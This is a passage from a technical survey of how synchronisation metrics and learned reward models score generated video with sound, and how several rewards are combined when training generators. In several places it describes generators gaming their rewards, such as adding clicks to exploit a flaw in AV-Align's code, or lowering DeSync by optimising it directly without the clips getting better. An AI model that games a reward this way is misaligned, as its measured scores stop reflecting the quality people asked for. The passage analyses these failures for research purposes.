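AV-Align doesn't measure what the sound is, so a trumpet note at the moment a dog barks on screen counts as a match. Steady sounds such as rain have few clear onsets to compare. Even the original videos in VGGSound, a collection of YouTube clips, score only 0.51, partly because many of their sounds come from things outside the frame. *A Simple but Strong Baseline for Sounding Video Generation* (2024) also points out a flaw in the official code, which lets several onsets match the same motion peak. If ten rapid onsets all fall near two peaks, the code computes 10 / (10 + 2 − 10) = 5, though the maximum score should be 1. A generator trained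 on that version could get a higher reward by adding clicks.

Synchformer, by Iashin, Xie and colleagues (2024), estimates how far the sound is ahead of or behind the picture. It chooses among 21 offsets, from −2 to +2 seconds in steps of 0.2, so guessing would be exactly right about 5% of the time. Training needs no human labels, because the researchers can shift the sound of a real video by a known amount. On videos of people talking, Synchformer picked the exact offset 86.5% of the time. On videos with only occasional cues, such as a single bark, it picked the exact offset 46.8% of the time and came within one step 67.1% of the time.

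DeSync is a quality indicator calculated from these predictions. *LiveAudio* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which follows the evaluation code of the sound generator *MMAudio* (2024). Synchformer predicts one offset for the first 4.8 seconds of an eight-second clip and another for the last 4.8 seconds, and DeSync is the average of their absolute values. Offsets of −0.4 and +0.2 seconds give a DeSync of 0.3, and lower is better. Synchformer outputs an offset even when the sound is missing or wrong, which is a weakness of DeSync. Iashin and colleagues trained an extra output to recognise clips that no shift could synchronise, but DeSync does not use it.

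Embedding methods measure whether a sound and a picture match in meaning. ImageBind scores the match by cosine similarity, as CLIP does for a picture and a text. In the version that *LiveAudio* describes, the vectors are averages over four video frames and three two-second pieces of sound, so moving a dog's bark by half a second changes the score very little. JavisScore is designed to account for timing as well. According to *3MDiT* (2025), it computes ImageBind similarity in short overlapping windows and averages only the worst matches.

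### What the older metrics detect

In *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?*, Sharma and Tapadiya (2026) distorted 75 real, well-synchronised clips by increasing amounts and checked whether each metric's score got worse as the distortion grew. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the score always got worse and 0 if it did not respond.

| Metric | Sound shifted in time | Sound sped up or slowed down | Fragments shuffled | Sound muted at intervals |
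|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Align | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| ImageBind | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| JavisScore | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Synchformer/DeSync | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

Synchformer is by far the best at detecting timing shifts between sound and picture, which it was trained to do, while JavisScore responds most to missing sound. The four metrics' scores barely agreed on the undistorted clips (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.066, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer who uses one of them as a reward is therefore also choosing which failures to penalise.

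Generated clips can have the wrong kind of sound, whereas shifting the sound in a real clip changes only its timing. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Time Shifts*, give the example of a plastic cup that lands on a soft carpet with the sound of shattering glass. They ran ten video-to-audio models on each of 2,267 real videos, and annotators compared every pair of soundtracks for the same video. JavisScore matched the annotators' choices 69.4% of the time, DeSync 61.2% and AV-Align 55.4%. JavisScore probably beat DeSync here because many soundtracks had the wrong kind of sound. An omni-modal model that Qian and colleagues trained on such choices reached 72.4%, only three points above JavisScore.

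General omni-modal models can recognise both the event and the sound, but those tested were poor at judging whether the two were synchronised. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni labelled 98% of shifted clips as synchronised. It was right about every unaltered clip but only 1.4% of the shifted ones. In *AVTrace*, Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on a similar yes/no question, and all five did worse than a judge that always gave the more common answer. These models seem to infer the sound from the picture instead of checking when it occurs. Targeted training on about 10,000 examples raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on Wen and colleagues' synchronisation test from 34.3% to 83.1%. *SyncRA* (2026) cautions that ordinary fine-tuning on answers does not by itself fix the problem.

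### SyncReward's ratings of generated clips

For *SyncReward*, Guan, Ba and colleagues (2026) collected ratings for 80,000 clips from eight generators that produce picture and sound together, including Veo 3, Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and LTX-2.3. The prompts cover speech, instruments, ambient sounds such as rain and traffic, and "onset" sounds such as footsteps and impacts. A language model rewrote each prompt so that every sound had a visible source, because raters cannot judge the timing of an off-screen narrator's voice.

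Five professional annotators judged each clip without knowing which generator had made it. They first decided whether the sound was related to the picture. If it was, they rated the clip 0 (not synchronised), 1 (partly synchronised) or 2 (fully synchronised). The rating therefore mainly measures timing, and a related soundtrack is mostly a condition for getting one. The ratings give the model little information about how to score an unrelated soundtrack.

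### How SyncReward learns

The first training stage uses real clips and no human ratings. Guan and colleagues cut 4.75 seconds of video into 18 overlapping half-second segments, and two encoders turn each segment into a video vector v and an audio vector a. For segment t of clip b, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(sim(v(b,t), a(b,t)) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(v(b,t), a(b′,t′)) / τ)]

where sim is the similarity of two vectors and the sum covers every audio segment in the batch. The constant τ, which the model also learns, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when a video segment is more similar to its own sound than to the others. A second term does the same with sound and picture exchanged.

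The wrong sounds, called negatives, determine what the encoders learn. Each processor handled two clips at a time, so a video segment had one correct sound, 17 negatives from its own clip and 18 from the other clip. If the segment shows a dog barking, recognising the dog may be enough to reject sounds from the other clip, which usually has different content. The sounds from the same clip may all be barks, which only timing can separate. Iashin and colleagues had already pre-trained Synchformer with both kinds of negative, so the larger change in SyncReward is the second stage.

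In that stage, the encoders stay fixed. A small Transformer takes the 18 video vectors and 18 audio vectors, and a scoring layer produces a number z, which becomes the score:

R = 2 × sigmoid(z)

This keeps the score between 0 and 2, like the ratings. The loss combines regression and ranking:

loss = regression loss + 0.1 × ranking loss

The regression loss is close to the average distance between score and rating, with a gentler penalty for errors below 0.1. The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over pairs of clips whose ratings differ by at least 0.75. Suppose two clips have ratings of 1.6 and 0.4 but scores of 1.2 and 1.0. The regression loss is 0.45 and the ranking loss is 0.60, for a weighted total of 0.51. Both losses push the two scores apart, and the regression loss also pulls each score towards its rating.

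The regression and ranking losses work better together. The full model's rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.782, compared with 0.754 without the regression loss and 0.738 without the ranking loss.

### How well SyncReward agrees with people

Guan and colleagues tested SyncReward on 1,000 new clips, 125 from each generator. Three annotators rated each clip, and the table gives each scorer's rank correlation with the average rating.

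| Scorer | Speech | Onset | Instrument | Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Align | 0.044 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.153 |
| Synchformer | 0.329 | 0.473 | 0.320 | 0.565 |
| SparseSelector | 0.472 | 0.483 | 0.484 | 0.531 |
| Qian and colleagues' model | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.219 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-Omni, untuned | 0.363 | 0.268 | 0.236 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-Omni, tuned on the same ratings | 0.695 | 0.686 | 0.647 | 0.772 |
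| SyncReward | 0.797 | 0.705 | 0.681 | 0.821 |

For speech, tuning on the ratings raised Qwen3-Omni's correlation by 0.332, and SyncReward scored 0.102 higher than the tuned model. Training on new data, without changing the architecture, therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the untuned model and SyncReward. For the other kinds of sound, tuning raised the correlation by 0.25 to 0.42, and SyncReward led the tuned model by only 0.02 to 0.05. With 169 to 276 clips of each kind, that lead could be due to chance. SyncReward does have the practical advantage of being smaller, with 1.6 billion parameters to Qwen3-Omni's 30 billion.

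Even SyncReward's lead on speech may come from data, because it also learned from real clips in its first stage. That stage alone gave an overall correlation of 0.605, while training the scoring layer on human ratings without that stage gave 0.409. The scoring layer probably could not recover timing information that the original encoders discarded. Removing the same-clip negatives lowered the full model's correlation from 0.782 to 0.706, and removing the other-clip negatives lowered it to 0.741.

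The kind of training data matters too. Qian and colleagues' model learned from human choices but is close to useless on speech in this test. Its training videos were real rather than generated, and its annotators compared soundtracks that often had the wrong sound, whereas this test includes only related sounds. SparseSelector, an older and smaller offset predictor, beats Synchformer on speech, perhaps because its developers first trained it on videos of people talking. SyncReward may do worse on new generators, since all eight generators in the test also supplied its training clips.

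Any two annotators gave a clip the same rating only 52% to 55% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.23. At most 2.3% of comparisons paired a rating of 0 with a rating of 2, so most disagreements involved the middle rating of 1. The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.45 to 0.50. By the correction used earlier for GSRM, the average of three such ratings has a reliability of about 0.73, which limits even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.85. SyncReward's 0.782 is close to that limit, so this test can show little further improvement.

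### Choosing clips and training with SyncReward

Guan and colleagues used four rewards with the generator LTX-2.3, both for best-of-16 selection and for training. They trained the generator with DiffusionNFT, which moves it towards its higher-scoring outputs and away from its lower-scoring ones. People then compared clips on synchronisation alone and were told to ignore picture quality and how well the visuals followed the prompt.

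| Reward | Human preference, best-of-16 (%) | Human preference, training (%) | DeSync, best-of-16 | DeSync, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LTX-2.3) | 32.3 | 32.3 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| AV-Align | 36.2 | 40.7 | 0.300 | 0.380 |
| Synchformer | 38.9 | 45.0 | 0.125 | 0.185 |
| Qian and colleagues' model | 52.6 | 53.7 | 0.267 | 0.417 |
| SyncReward | 63.7 | 65.8 | 0.205 | 0.187 |

The preference percentages are provisional. The researchers estimated them from comparisons with the original generator and plan to replace them with results from comparisons between all the methods. SyncReward's lead is large, but its exact size could change.

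Selecting outputs by Synchformer gave the lowest DeSync, as expected, but people preferred those outputs much less than the ones selected by SyncReward. Qian and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a best-of-N test, where selecting by DeSync cut DeSync from 1.08 to 0.16 seconds but lowered AV-Align from 0.070 to 0.054 and barely changed JavisScore.

Training for synchronisation can also damage qualities that the reward doesn't measure. In one example, a singer's voice matched the picture better after training and the SyncReward score rose from 0.62 to 1.63, but the instrument specified in the prompt had disappeared. A broader reward such as *VA-Judger*, which also covers faithfulness to the prompt, could penalise this.

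### AV-GRPO: changing one modality at a time

When a generator produces both picture and sound, a single reward does not show which of them raised the score. Suppose one clip has a clear soundtrack and a blurred picture, another has the reverse, and the first gets a slightly higher total. Ordinary GRPO then makes both the clear sound and the blurred picture more likely. Another problem with synchronisation scores is that some pictures are easier to match with sound than others. For the same prompt, one video may show a dog barking once and another six times.

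Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AV-GRPO*, deal with both problems by holding one modality fixed. Their generator, LTX-2.3, has a video network and an audio network that exchange information as they remove noise. To train the video network, they generate one soundtrack and then eight videos to go with it. The reward for video i is

reward(i) = quality and text match of video i + synchronisation of video i with the shared soundtrack

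All eight videos share the same soundtrack, so its quality would cancel out. The remaining differences come from the videos, and only the video network changes. After four training steps, audio and video switch roles. *OmniNFT* (2026) instead lets both vary and sends each reward to the part of the generator that it evaluates.

Xu and colleagues store and reuse all the intermediate states of the fixed modality. Fixing only the finished soundtrack would not be enough, because the video network receives information from the unfinished sound at every step. Freezing one network also saves memory, which let them train all 22 billion parameters on eight graphics processors.

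Both networks' rewards include DeSync. The video reward adds VideoReward's visual quality score and CLIP similarity, while the audio reward adds Audiobox Aesthetics and CLAP similarity. In early runs, the audio network learned to raise its quality and synchronisation scores, but its sounds matched the prompt less well. The researchers then counted only CLAP similarity whenever a group's average CLAP score fell below a threshold.

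The next table shows results on JavisBench, a test of joint audio and video generation. GDPO, the comparison method, standardises each reward separately but varies both modalities at once. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

| Measure | Original LTX-2.3 | GDPO | AV-GRPO, LoRA | AV-GRPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSync (lower is better) | 0.757 | 0.708 | 0.554 | 0.607 |
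| JavisScore | 0.183 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.222 |
| AV-Align | 0.354 | 0.360 | 0.382 | 0.398 |
| ImageBind, picture and sound | 0.212 | 0.224 | 0.236 | 0.247 |
| Audio quality | 5.097 | 5.406 | 5.633 | 5.798 |
| Visual quality | 5.855 | 5.870 | 5.816 | 5.902 |

The fall in DeSync is weak evidence of better synchronisation because DeSync was part of the reward. The rises in JavisScore and ImageBind similarity are stronger evidence because neither was in the reward. AV-Align also rose, but its scores hardly agree with human judgements of generated clips. The gains in picture quality are small and uneven. Visual quality fell slightly with LoRA, and on a second test, VABench, full training left visual realism almost unchanged (from 4.399 to 4.395).

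These measures are all automatic, so they do not show that people would notice the improvement. The comparison with GDPO does not isolate the effect of holding one modality fixed, because AV-GRPO also trains the two networks in turn and weights the steps of video generation differently.

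## Combining several indicators into one reward

AV-GRPO's video reward adds scores for visual quality, text match and synchronisation. Any such sum determines how much a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another, even if nobody chose that trade-off deliberately. Developers can set the trade-off by hand, fit it to human preferences, or train a model to judge the whole output.

### Adding measurements to a learned score

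Work on text offers a precedent for giving a reward model named measurements on top of what it learns for itself. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to score chat replies, first from the text alone and then with four measurements added. These were the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how close its meaning is to the prompt. The score becomes

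r = w · h + φ · f + Σ ψ(i,k) × h(i) × f(k)

where h is the text encoder's vector, f is the list of measurements, and w, φ and ψ are learned weights. The last term is the interaction, which multiplies entries of the text vector by the measurements. It lets the weight of a measurement depend on the text, so a refusal could raise the score of a reply to a dangerous request and lower the score of a reply to a harmless one.

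The table shows results for the best of the ten models. ROC-AUC measures how well the scores separate preferred from rejected replies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Input | ROC-AUC | Pairwise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72 |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74 |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75 |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78 |
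| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83 |

By themselves, the measurements barely distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. For example, 72% to 73% of replies in both groups are refusals. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the measurements help through their interactions. The table fits the explanation that the measurements carry overlapping information at least as well, because the four separate gains add up to 0.16 while the joint gain is 0.10. Oprea and Bâra report no version without the interaction term, so its contribution is unknown.

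Visual or auditory measurements would enter this formula through f, though this is an extrapolation, since Oprea and Bâra tested only text and mention multimodal signals as future work. If the encoder receives only the transcript, h is the same for the clear and garbled spoken replies of "Canberra", and w · h cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. With DNSMOS and pitch variation in f, the scores could differ. The interaction term could also give pitch variation more weight in a bedtime story than in a news bulletin. The benefit might be larger than in text, because an encoder can in principle work out a reply's length from its words but cannot detect a crackle from a transcript. It would probably be smaller for an encoder that already receives the audio.

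### Weighted sums and their exchange rates

Most developers use something simpler, a weighted sum with weights chosen by hand. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), from the speech company Inworld, gives a typical example. The reward has three parts, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

word reward = exp(−2.5 × word error rate)

speaker reward = (cosine similarity + 1) / 2

quality reward = (DNSMOS − 1) / 4

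Inworld gave the three parts equal weight, but the rescaling formulas also act as weights. When transcription is nearly perfect, an extra two percentage points of word errors lowers that part's rescaled score by about 0.05. A fall of 0.1 in cosine similarity or 0.2 in DNSMOS lowers the score for its part by the same amount. The reward therefore treats these three changes as equally bad, and nothing in the report suggests that Inworld checked this with listeners.

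The weights can determine which clip gets the higher reward. For example, clip A scores 1.00 for intelligibility and 0.65 for DNSMOS (rescaled from 3.6), while clip B scores 0.95 and 0.70 (rescaled from 3.8).

| Weights (intelligibility, quality) | Clip A | Clip B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.895 | 0.875 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.825 | tie |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.790 | 0.800 | B |

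If these two clips formed a GRPO group, dividing by the standard deviation would turn either small difference into advantages of +1 and −1, so moving from the first set of weights to the last would reverse the direction of training. Changing the rescaling can also change which clip gets the higher reward. If a developer divided DNSMOS by 5 instead of using Inworld's formula, the quality scores would be 0.72 and 0.76, and A would come out ahead with equal weights.

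VisionReward fits its checklist weights to human preferences, which at least gives them a basis. Inworld's sum did work as a training signal. A model trained on the sum improved on all three measures, and models trained on one part alone each improved on that part's measure. The smaller of Inworld's two generators had its word error rate on English tests fall from 7.9% to 6.3% over the full training, which included this stage. Because the reward included all of these measures, they do not show whether listeners heard an improvement.

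Some rewards make sense only for certain requests. Inworld's design applies a speaking-style reward only when the script has a style tag, such as one for whispering, so a sentence without a tag is not penalized for lacking a style that nobody requested.

### Making the weakest part count

As with VisionReward's checklist, a weighted sum lets a strong part make up for a very weak one. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* limits this with a weighted harmonic mean of its two rewards, one from character errors and one from the recogniser's likelihood for the intended text:

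error reward = 1 − tanh(3 × character error rate)

likelihood reward = exp(log-likelihood / 3)

reward = 1 / (0.6 / error reward + 0.4 / likelihood reward)

Suppose one recording scores 1.0 for errors and 0.2 for likelihood, and another scores 0.6 for both. With the same weights, a sum ranks the first recording higher, by 0.68 to 0.60, while the harmonic mean ranks the second higher, by 0.60 to 0.38. Under the harmonic mean, a small gain in the first recording's likelihood score adds about 17 times as much to the reward as an equal gain in its error score, so training concentrates on the weaker score. In the earlier example, where equal weights gave a tie, an equally weighted harmonic mean ranks clip B higher, by 0.81 to 0.79, because B's lower score is higher than the other clip's lower score.

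The drawback is that an unreliable indicator gains influence whenever its score is low. Very short recordings, for example, got low likelihood rewards because the recogniser had little context. GRPO compares recordings of the same sentence, so all of them are affected, but the likelihood reward still counts for more on short sentences than on long ones.

Listeners did prefer the results for one generator, CosyVoice2. Its mean opinion score in English rose from 4.22 to 4.26 with the error reward alone, to 4.31 with the likelihood reward alone and to 4.43 with both. Ten native speakers rated 30 recordings in each of four languages, and the combined reward gave a statistically significant improvement in all four. For a second generator, Llasa-1B, naturalness did not improve significantly. Shin and colleagues' Korean voice became monotonous under a similar pair of rewards, so the effect evidently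 depends on the generator or on details of the training. The study did not compare the harmonic mean with an ordinary weighted sum, so it is unclear whether the harmonic mean itself helped.

### Different mixes with the same total

Any rule that combines the rewards into one number before GRPO computes its advantages also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two yes-or-no rewards and a group of two outputs. If one output earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image captioners, proves in general that outputs with the same total reward get the same advantage, even if their strengths differ.

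GDPO computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds them, so an output that earns both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single reward. In text-only tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, it did better than GRPO on both correctness and constraints such as length. However, it cannot resolve every conflict between rewards. If three outputs earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when weighted equally. The GDPO paper nevertheless gives these numbers as a case in which the method preserves the difference.

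Normalising each reward separately also removes accidental differences in scale. According to *CorrGRPO (2026)*, rewards with a larger scale dominate the standard deviation in ordinary GRPO, and smaller ones hardly affect it even when they are informative. But separate normalisation amplifies noise in each reward, so tiny differences in DNSMOS can count as much as real differences in intelligibility.

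Overlapping indicators cause a further problem, which *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization (2026)* describes. After each reward has been given the same spread, the covariance between the total and reward k is

w(1) × ρ(1,k) + w(2) × ρ(2,k) + … + w(n) × ρ(n,k)

where ρ(j,k) is the correlation between rewards j and k. Suppose a developer adds DNSMOS, UTMOS and speaker similarity with weights of 1, and the first two correlate at 0.8 but not with the third. The covariance is 1.8 for each of the two quality predictors and 1 for speaker similarity. Adding a second predictor of much the same quality has nearly doubled the pull of that quality, although all the weights are equal.

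Weights can also fail when one goal is much easier than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that a model often pursues the easier goal even if its weight is low. To prevent this, they count the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a set threshold. For the two clips above, such a rule might count sound quality only when intelligibility is at least 0.98. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, clip A would keep its 0.79 and clip B would fall from 0.80 to 0.38. The threshold guarantees that intelligibility takes priority, but a single transcription error by the recogniser could remove a good clip's entire quality reward.

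### OmniNFT: sending each reward to the right network

AV-GRPO holds one modality fixed because a total reward doesn't show whether the picture or the sound was good. For *OmniNFT*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues generated eight clips for each of 175 prompts and computed separate advantages for video and audio. In nearly half of the 1,400 clips, one advantage was positive and the other negative. That is about the rate expected if the two qualities were unrelated, so picture quality barely predicts sound quality.

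In one of their examples, a clip has an advantage of −0.4 for video and +0.3 for audio. The sum is −0.1, which would slightly discourage both the poor picture and the good sound. OmniNFT instead trains each network on the rewards that concern it:

advantage for the video network = video advantage + synchronisation advantage

advantage for the audio network = audio advantage + synchronisation advantage

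The two networks exchange information as they generate, so some of the video network's training signal still reaches the audio network. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that the early layers of both networks mostly shape their own modality, while later layers handle synchronisation. They therefore reduce by 10% the video signal reaching the first ten layers of the audio network. They also give extra weight to the parts of the picture that the audio network uses most, which tend to be the sources of the sound, such as a speaker's face.

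Separate advantages solve the credit assignment problem, but their accuracy depends on the indicators used to compute them. OmniNFT uses VideoReward and HPSv3 for the picture, Audiobox Aesthetics for the sound, CLAP for the match between sound and text, and DeSync for timing.

### Pareto-guided combination

A developer can use Pareto dominance to avoid choosing weights, up to a point. One output dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The outputs that no other output dominates form the Pareto frontier. Clips A and B from the weighting example are both on the frontier because A is more intelligible and B has better sound quality. Both would dominate a clip with A's sound quality and B's intelligibility, so no positive weights could make that clip the best of the three.

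In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this idea to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. They start with four rewards: CLIP similarity, the preference score HPS, and two newer preference models called ICT and HP. For each prompt, they generate 50 images and find the frontier. Training then moves the scores of dominated images towards it. They use optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points with the least total movement, to choose which image's scores should move towards which point on the frontier. Each prompt has its own frontier because the highest achievable scores differ between prompts, so a single target would be out of reach for some.

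The rewards conflict with one another. When Ba, Zhang and colleagues trained on CLIP similarity alone, it rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Their method also removes unreliable rewards. GPT-4o inspects images at intervals, and if it finds early signs of damage, training returns to an earlier version of the generator without the reward responsible. Only ICT and HP remained at the end. These two had matched human preferences in 88% of pairs, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP, although part of the test data came from the same earlier paper as ICT.

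After Pareto training, 48.0% of images beat the original generator's on both ICT and HP. Training on the weighted sums tested reached 26% to 30%, barely better than the roughly 25% an unchanged generator would reach by chance if the two rewards were unrelated. Training on HP alone reached 36.2%. People preferred the Pareto-trained images to those from a weighted sum in 79.6% of comparisons, and to those from HP alone in 61.3%.

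The smaller lead over HP alone suggests that much of the gain came from dropping the two weak rewards. All the weighted sums included all four rewards, and a sum of only ICT and HP would have been a fairer comparison. The method also provides no basis for choosing between points on the frontier, and the squared distances it minimises depend on the scale of each reward, so rescaling a reward still changes its implicit weight. Ba and colleagues tested only images.

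### Choosing the dimensions for each input

Fixed weights work poorly when requests differ, because counting matters for "How many people are there?" but hardly at all for "What is the mood of this painting?" *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-MDR, a scalar reward model that scores text answers about images and selects its criteria for each question. Its 21 dimensions include object counting, object location, emotion, geometry and privacy.

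VL-MDR computes one vector from the image and question, and another that also includes the answer. From the first vector, it estimates how relevant each dimension is and keeps the top three. It also computes an importance u for each, and turns these into weights that add up to 1:

weight(k) = exp(u(k)) / sum of exp(u(j)) over the three chosen dimensions

From the second vector, it computes a score s for each dimension. The reward is

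R = sum of weight(k) × sigmoid(s(k)) over the three chosen dimensions

Suppose the importances are 1.0, 0.5 and 0, which give weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If the answer's scores after the sigmoid are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the reward is 0.73. The weights depend only on the image and question, so two answers to the same question are always judged by the same criteria. Inworld's style tags do something similar for speech, but with a fixed rule instead of a learned one.

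The training data has 321,000 preference pairs. Three large vision-language models labelled which dimensions were relevant and which answer was better on each, and Chen, Huang and colleagues kept only pairs on which the three agreed with each other and with the original preference. The next table shows what each part of the design adds when the model is trained on 200,000 pairs and tested on VL-RewardBench.

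| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One score | 64.55 |
| 7 broad dimensions, with labels for each | 67.12 |
| 21 dimensions, without labels for each | 68.72 |
| 21 dimensions with labels, all used every time | 69.77 |
| 21 dimensions with labels, top three chosen | 70.81 |

Choosing dimensions for each input, the main idea of the design, adds only about one point. Most of the improvement comes from using many scores instead of one, even without labels specifying what each should measure. Without those labels, the model is more accurate than a single-score model but no easier to interpret, because its "counting" score may not measure counting.

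VL-MDR also runs in less than half the computing time of UnifiedReward-Think, a generative model of similar size. When trained on all its data, it scored 73.1% on the same test, compared with 71.5% for UnifiedReward-Think. Chen and colleagues did not test it on audio. A version for speech would need labels for dimensions such as pacing or background noise, and models that can assign those labels reliably.

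### VA-Judger: scoring the clip as a whole

All these rules assume that the separate scores cover what people care about. A clip can have a sharp picture, clean sound and good timing but still show the wrong event. Huang, Tu and colleagues built *VA-Judger* to score generated video and its sound as a whole, and compared it with a combination of separate metrics.

Three generators produced clips from rewritten captions of about 10,000 real clips from the web, films and television. The generated clips form 4,390 easy pairs, in which the clips come from different generators and one is clearly better, and 9,146 hard pairs, in which both clips come from the same generator with different random starting points. For each hard pair, annotators chose the better clip and marked which qualities explained their choice.

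VA-Judger scores both clips from 1 to 10 on five dimensions:

- match to the prompt
- consistency of picture and sound, including lip movements
- audio quality
- video quality
- completeness and coherence

VA-Judger gives a reason for each of its five scores, adds up the scores and names the clip with the higher total, so it also uses a sum with equal weights. Unlike a combination of metrics, the model has the prompt, picture and sound together when it produces each score.

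Training starts from Qwen3-Omni and has three stages. In the first, the model imitates assessments that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote of the easy pairs. In a pilot, Gemini had agreed with people on 80% of such pairs. It agreed with people on only 60% of hard pairs, so for the second stage Huang and colleagues kept only the 4,436 assessments that chose the same clip as the annotators and scored it higher on every quality the annotators had marked.

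The third stage is GRPO on nearly all the hard pairs, with the reward

reward = ½ × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of marked dimensions in the right order)

If an annotator preferred the first clip for its audio quality and consistency, and the model chooses that clip but scores both clips equally on consistency, the reward is 0.75. The second half of the reward discourages correct verdicts reached by luck, much like the dimension reward in UniSRM, though here the labels came from people rather than Gemini.

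### Do the parts add up to the whole?

The test has 1,150 new pairs, including 500 from five commercial generators that supplied no training data. For the comparison, Huang and colleagues combined seven metrics, including VideoReward, Audiobox Aesthetics, CLIP similarity, Synchformer's offset and JavisScore. They converted each metric to z-scores, reversed the sign of the offset, and averaged the results. The table shows percentage agreement with people.

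| Scorer | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Unseen generators | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavisScore | 60.00 | 55.60 | 55.40 | 57.04 |
| CLAP similarity | 51.25 | 52.00 | 66.20 | 57.91 |
| Seven metrics, majority vote | 64.50 | 52.00 | 50.00 | 55.48 |
| Seven metrics, average z-score | 67.00 | 58.00 | 52.40 | 58.70 |
| Untuned Qwen3-Omni, same five dimensions | 63.25 | 54.80 | 55.00 | 57.83 |
| VA-Judger | 76.25 | 66.00 | 63.40 | 68.43 |

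Averaging seven metrics gave 58.70%, hardly better than JavisScore alone, and VA-Judger beat it by almost ten points. This gap is weaker evidence against combining separate metrics than it appears, because the combination used equal weights and no human labels, while VA-Judger learned from thousands of human choices. Without that training, Qwen3-Omni scored the same five dimensions from the prompt, picture and sound together and did no better than the seven metrics combined. Most of VA-Judger's lead therefore comes from learning what people prefer. The paper does not test a combination with weights fitted to the same human choices, which would have been a better comparison.

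Fitted weights might not have helped with unseen generators, though. CLAP similarity, which was not among the seven metrics, agreed with people on 66.20% of pairs from those generators, slightly more than VA-Judger. Choosing the best of 32 metrics on those pairs exaggerates CLAP's strength a little, but 66% on 500 pairs is far above chance. On hard pairs from the training generators, CLAP was close to chance, so weights fitted to such pairs would have largely ignored it. Audiobox's production quality score fell from 64.25% on the easy pairs to 36.20% on unseen generators. An indicator's usefulness evidently depends on which faults the generators still have, and fixed weights cannot adjust when those faults change.

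### Better clips with worse measured timing

Huang and colleagues then used VA-Judger to train the generator LTX-2. For each prompt, the generator produces eight clips, and VA-Judger compares all 28 possible pairs. Each clip's scores are averages over its seven comparisons. The audio quality score goes to the audio network and the video quality score to the video network, while the average of the other three goes to both. The training method is OmniNFT's, but the rewards are different, so comparing the results with OmniNFT's mainly tests the rewards.

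Twenty people compared clips generated from 200 prompts. They chose the clip from the model trained with VA-Judger 62.30% of the time, the one from the OmniNFT version 27.63% of the time, and the one from the original model 10.08% of the time. The automatic measures mostly agree with these preferences, with one large exception.

| Measure | Original LTX-2 | Untuned Qwen3-Omni as reward | OmniNFT | VA-Judger |
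|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 2.248 | 2.908 | 3.727 | 3.942 |
| Motion quality | 0.697 | 0.635 | 0.947 | 1.183 |
| Audio quality | 4.767 | 4.900 | 5.399 | 5.610 |
| JavisScore | 0.074 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.230 |
| DeSync (lower is better) | 0.430 | 0.335 | 0.226 | 0.592 |

DeSync, the estimated timing error, fell by almost half with OmniNFT and rose by more than a third with VA-Judger. Huang and colleagues note that OmniNFT's reward included DeSync, so they think the low value likely results from optimising that metric directly and does not prove that the clips are better. DeSync also matched human preferences on only 56.35% of the test pairs, so a lower value does not guarantee a clip that people prefer.

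This interpretation can explain why OmniNFT's value fell, but not why VA-Judger's rose above that of the original generator. A model that scores the whole clip may be insensitive to fine timing. Only one of VA-Judger's five dimensions covers synchronisation, and it also covers whether the sound suits the picture. That score is then averaged with two others before it reaches the generator. A clip with the right sounds slightly out of time could therefore receive a higher reward than a well-timed clip with the wrong sounds. VA-Judger's underlying model, Qwen3-Omni, may also judge timing poorly, since Wen and colleagues found that it classified almost every shifted clip as synchronised.

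That cannot be the whole explanation, because training with the untuned Qwen3-Omni as the reward lowered DeSync to 0.335. Something VA-Judger learned from people's choices seems to explain the difference. VA-Judger may favour livelier clips. Training with it raised motion quality and increased Audiobox's measure of how much is going on in the soundtrack from 3.041 to 3.606, while training with the untuned model lowered both. Busier scenes may be harder to synchronise, or their synchronisation may be harder for Synchformer to measure.

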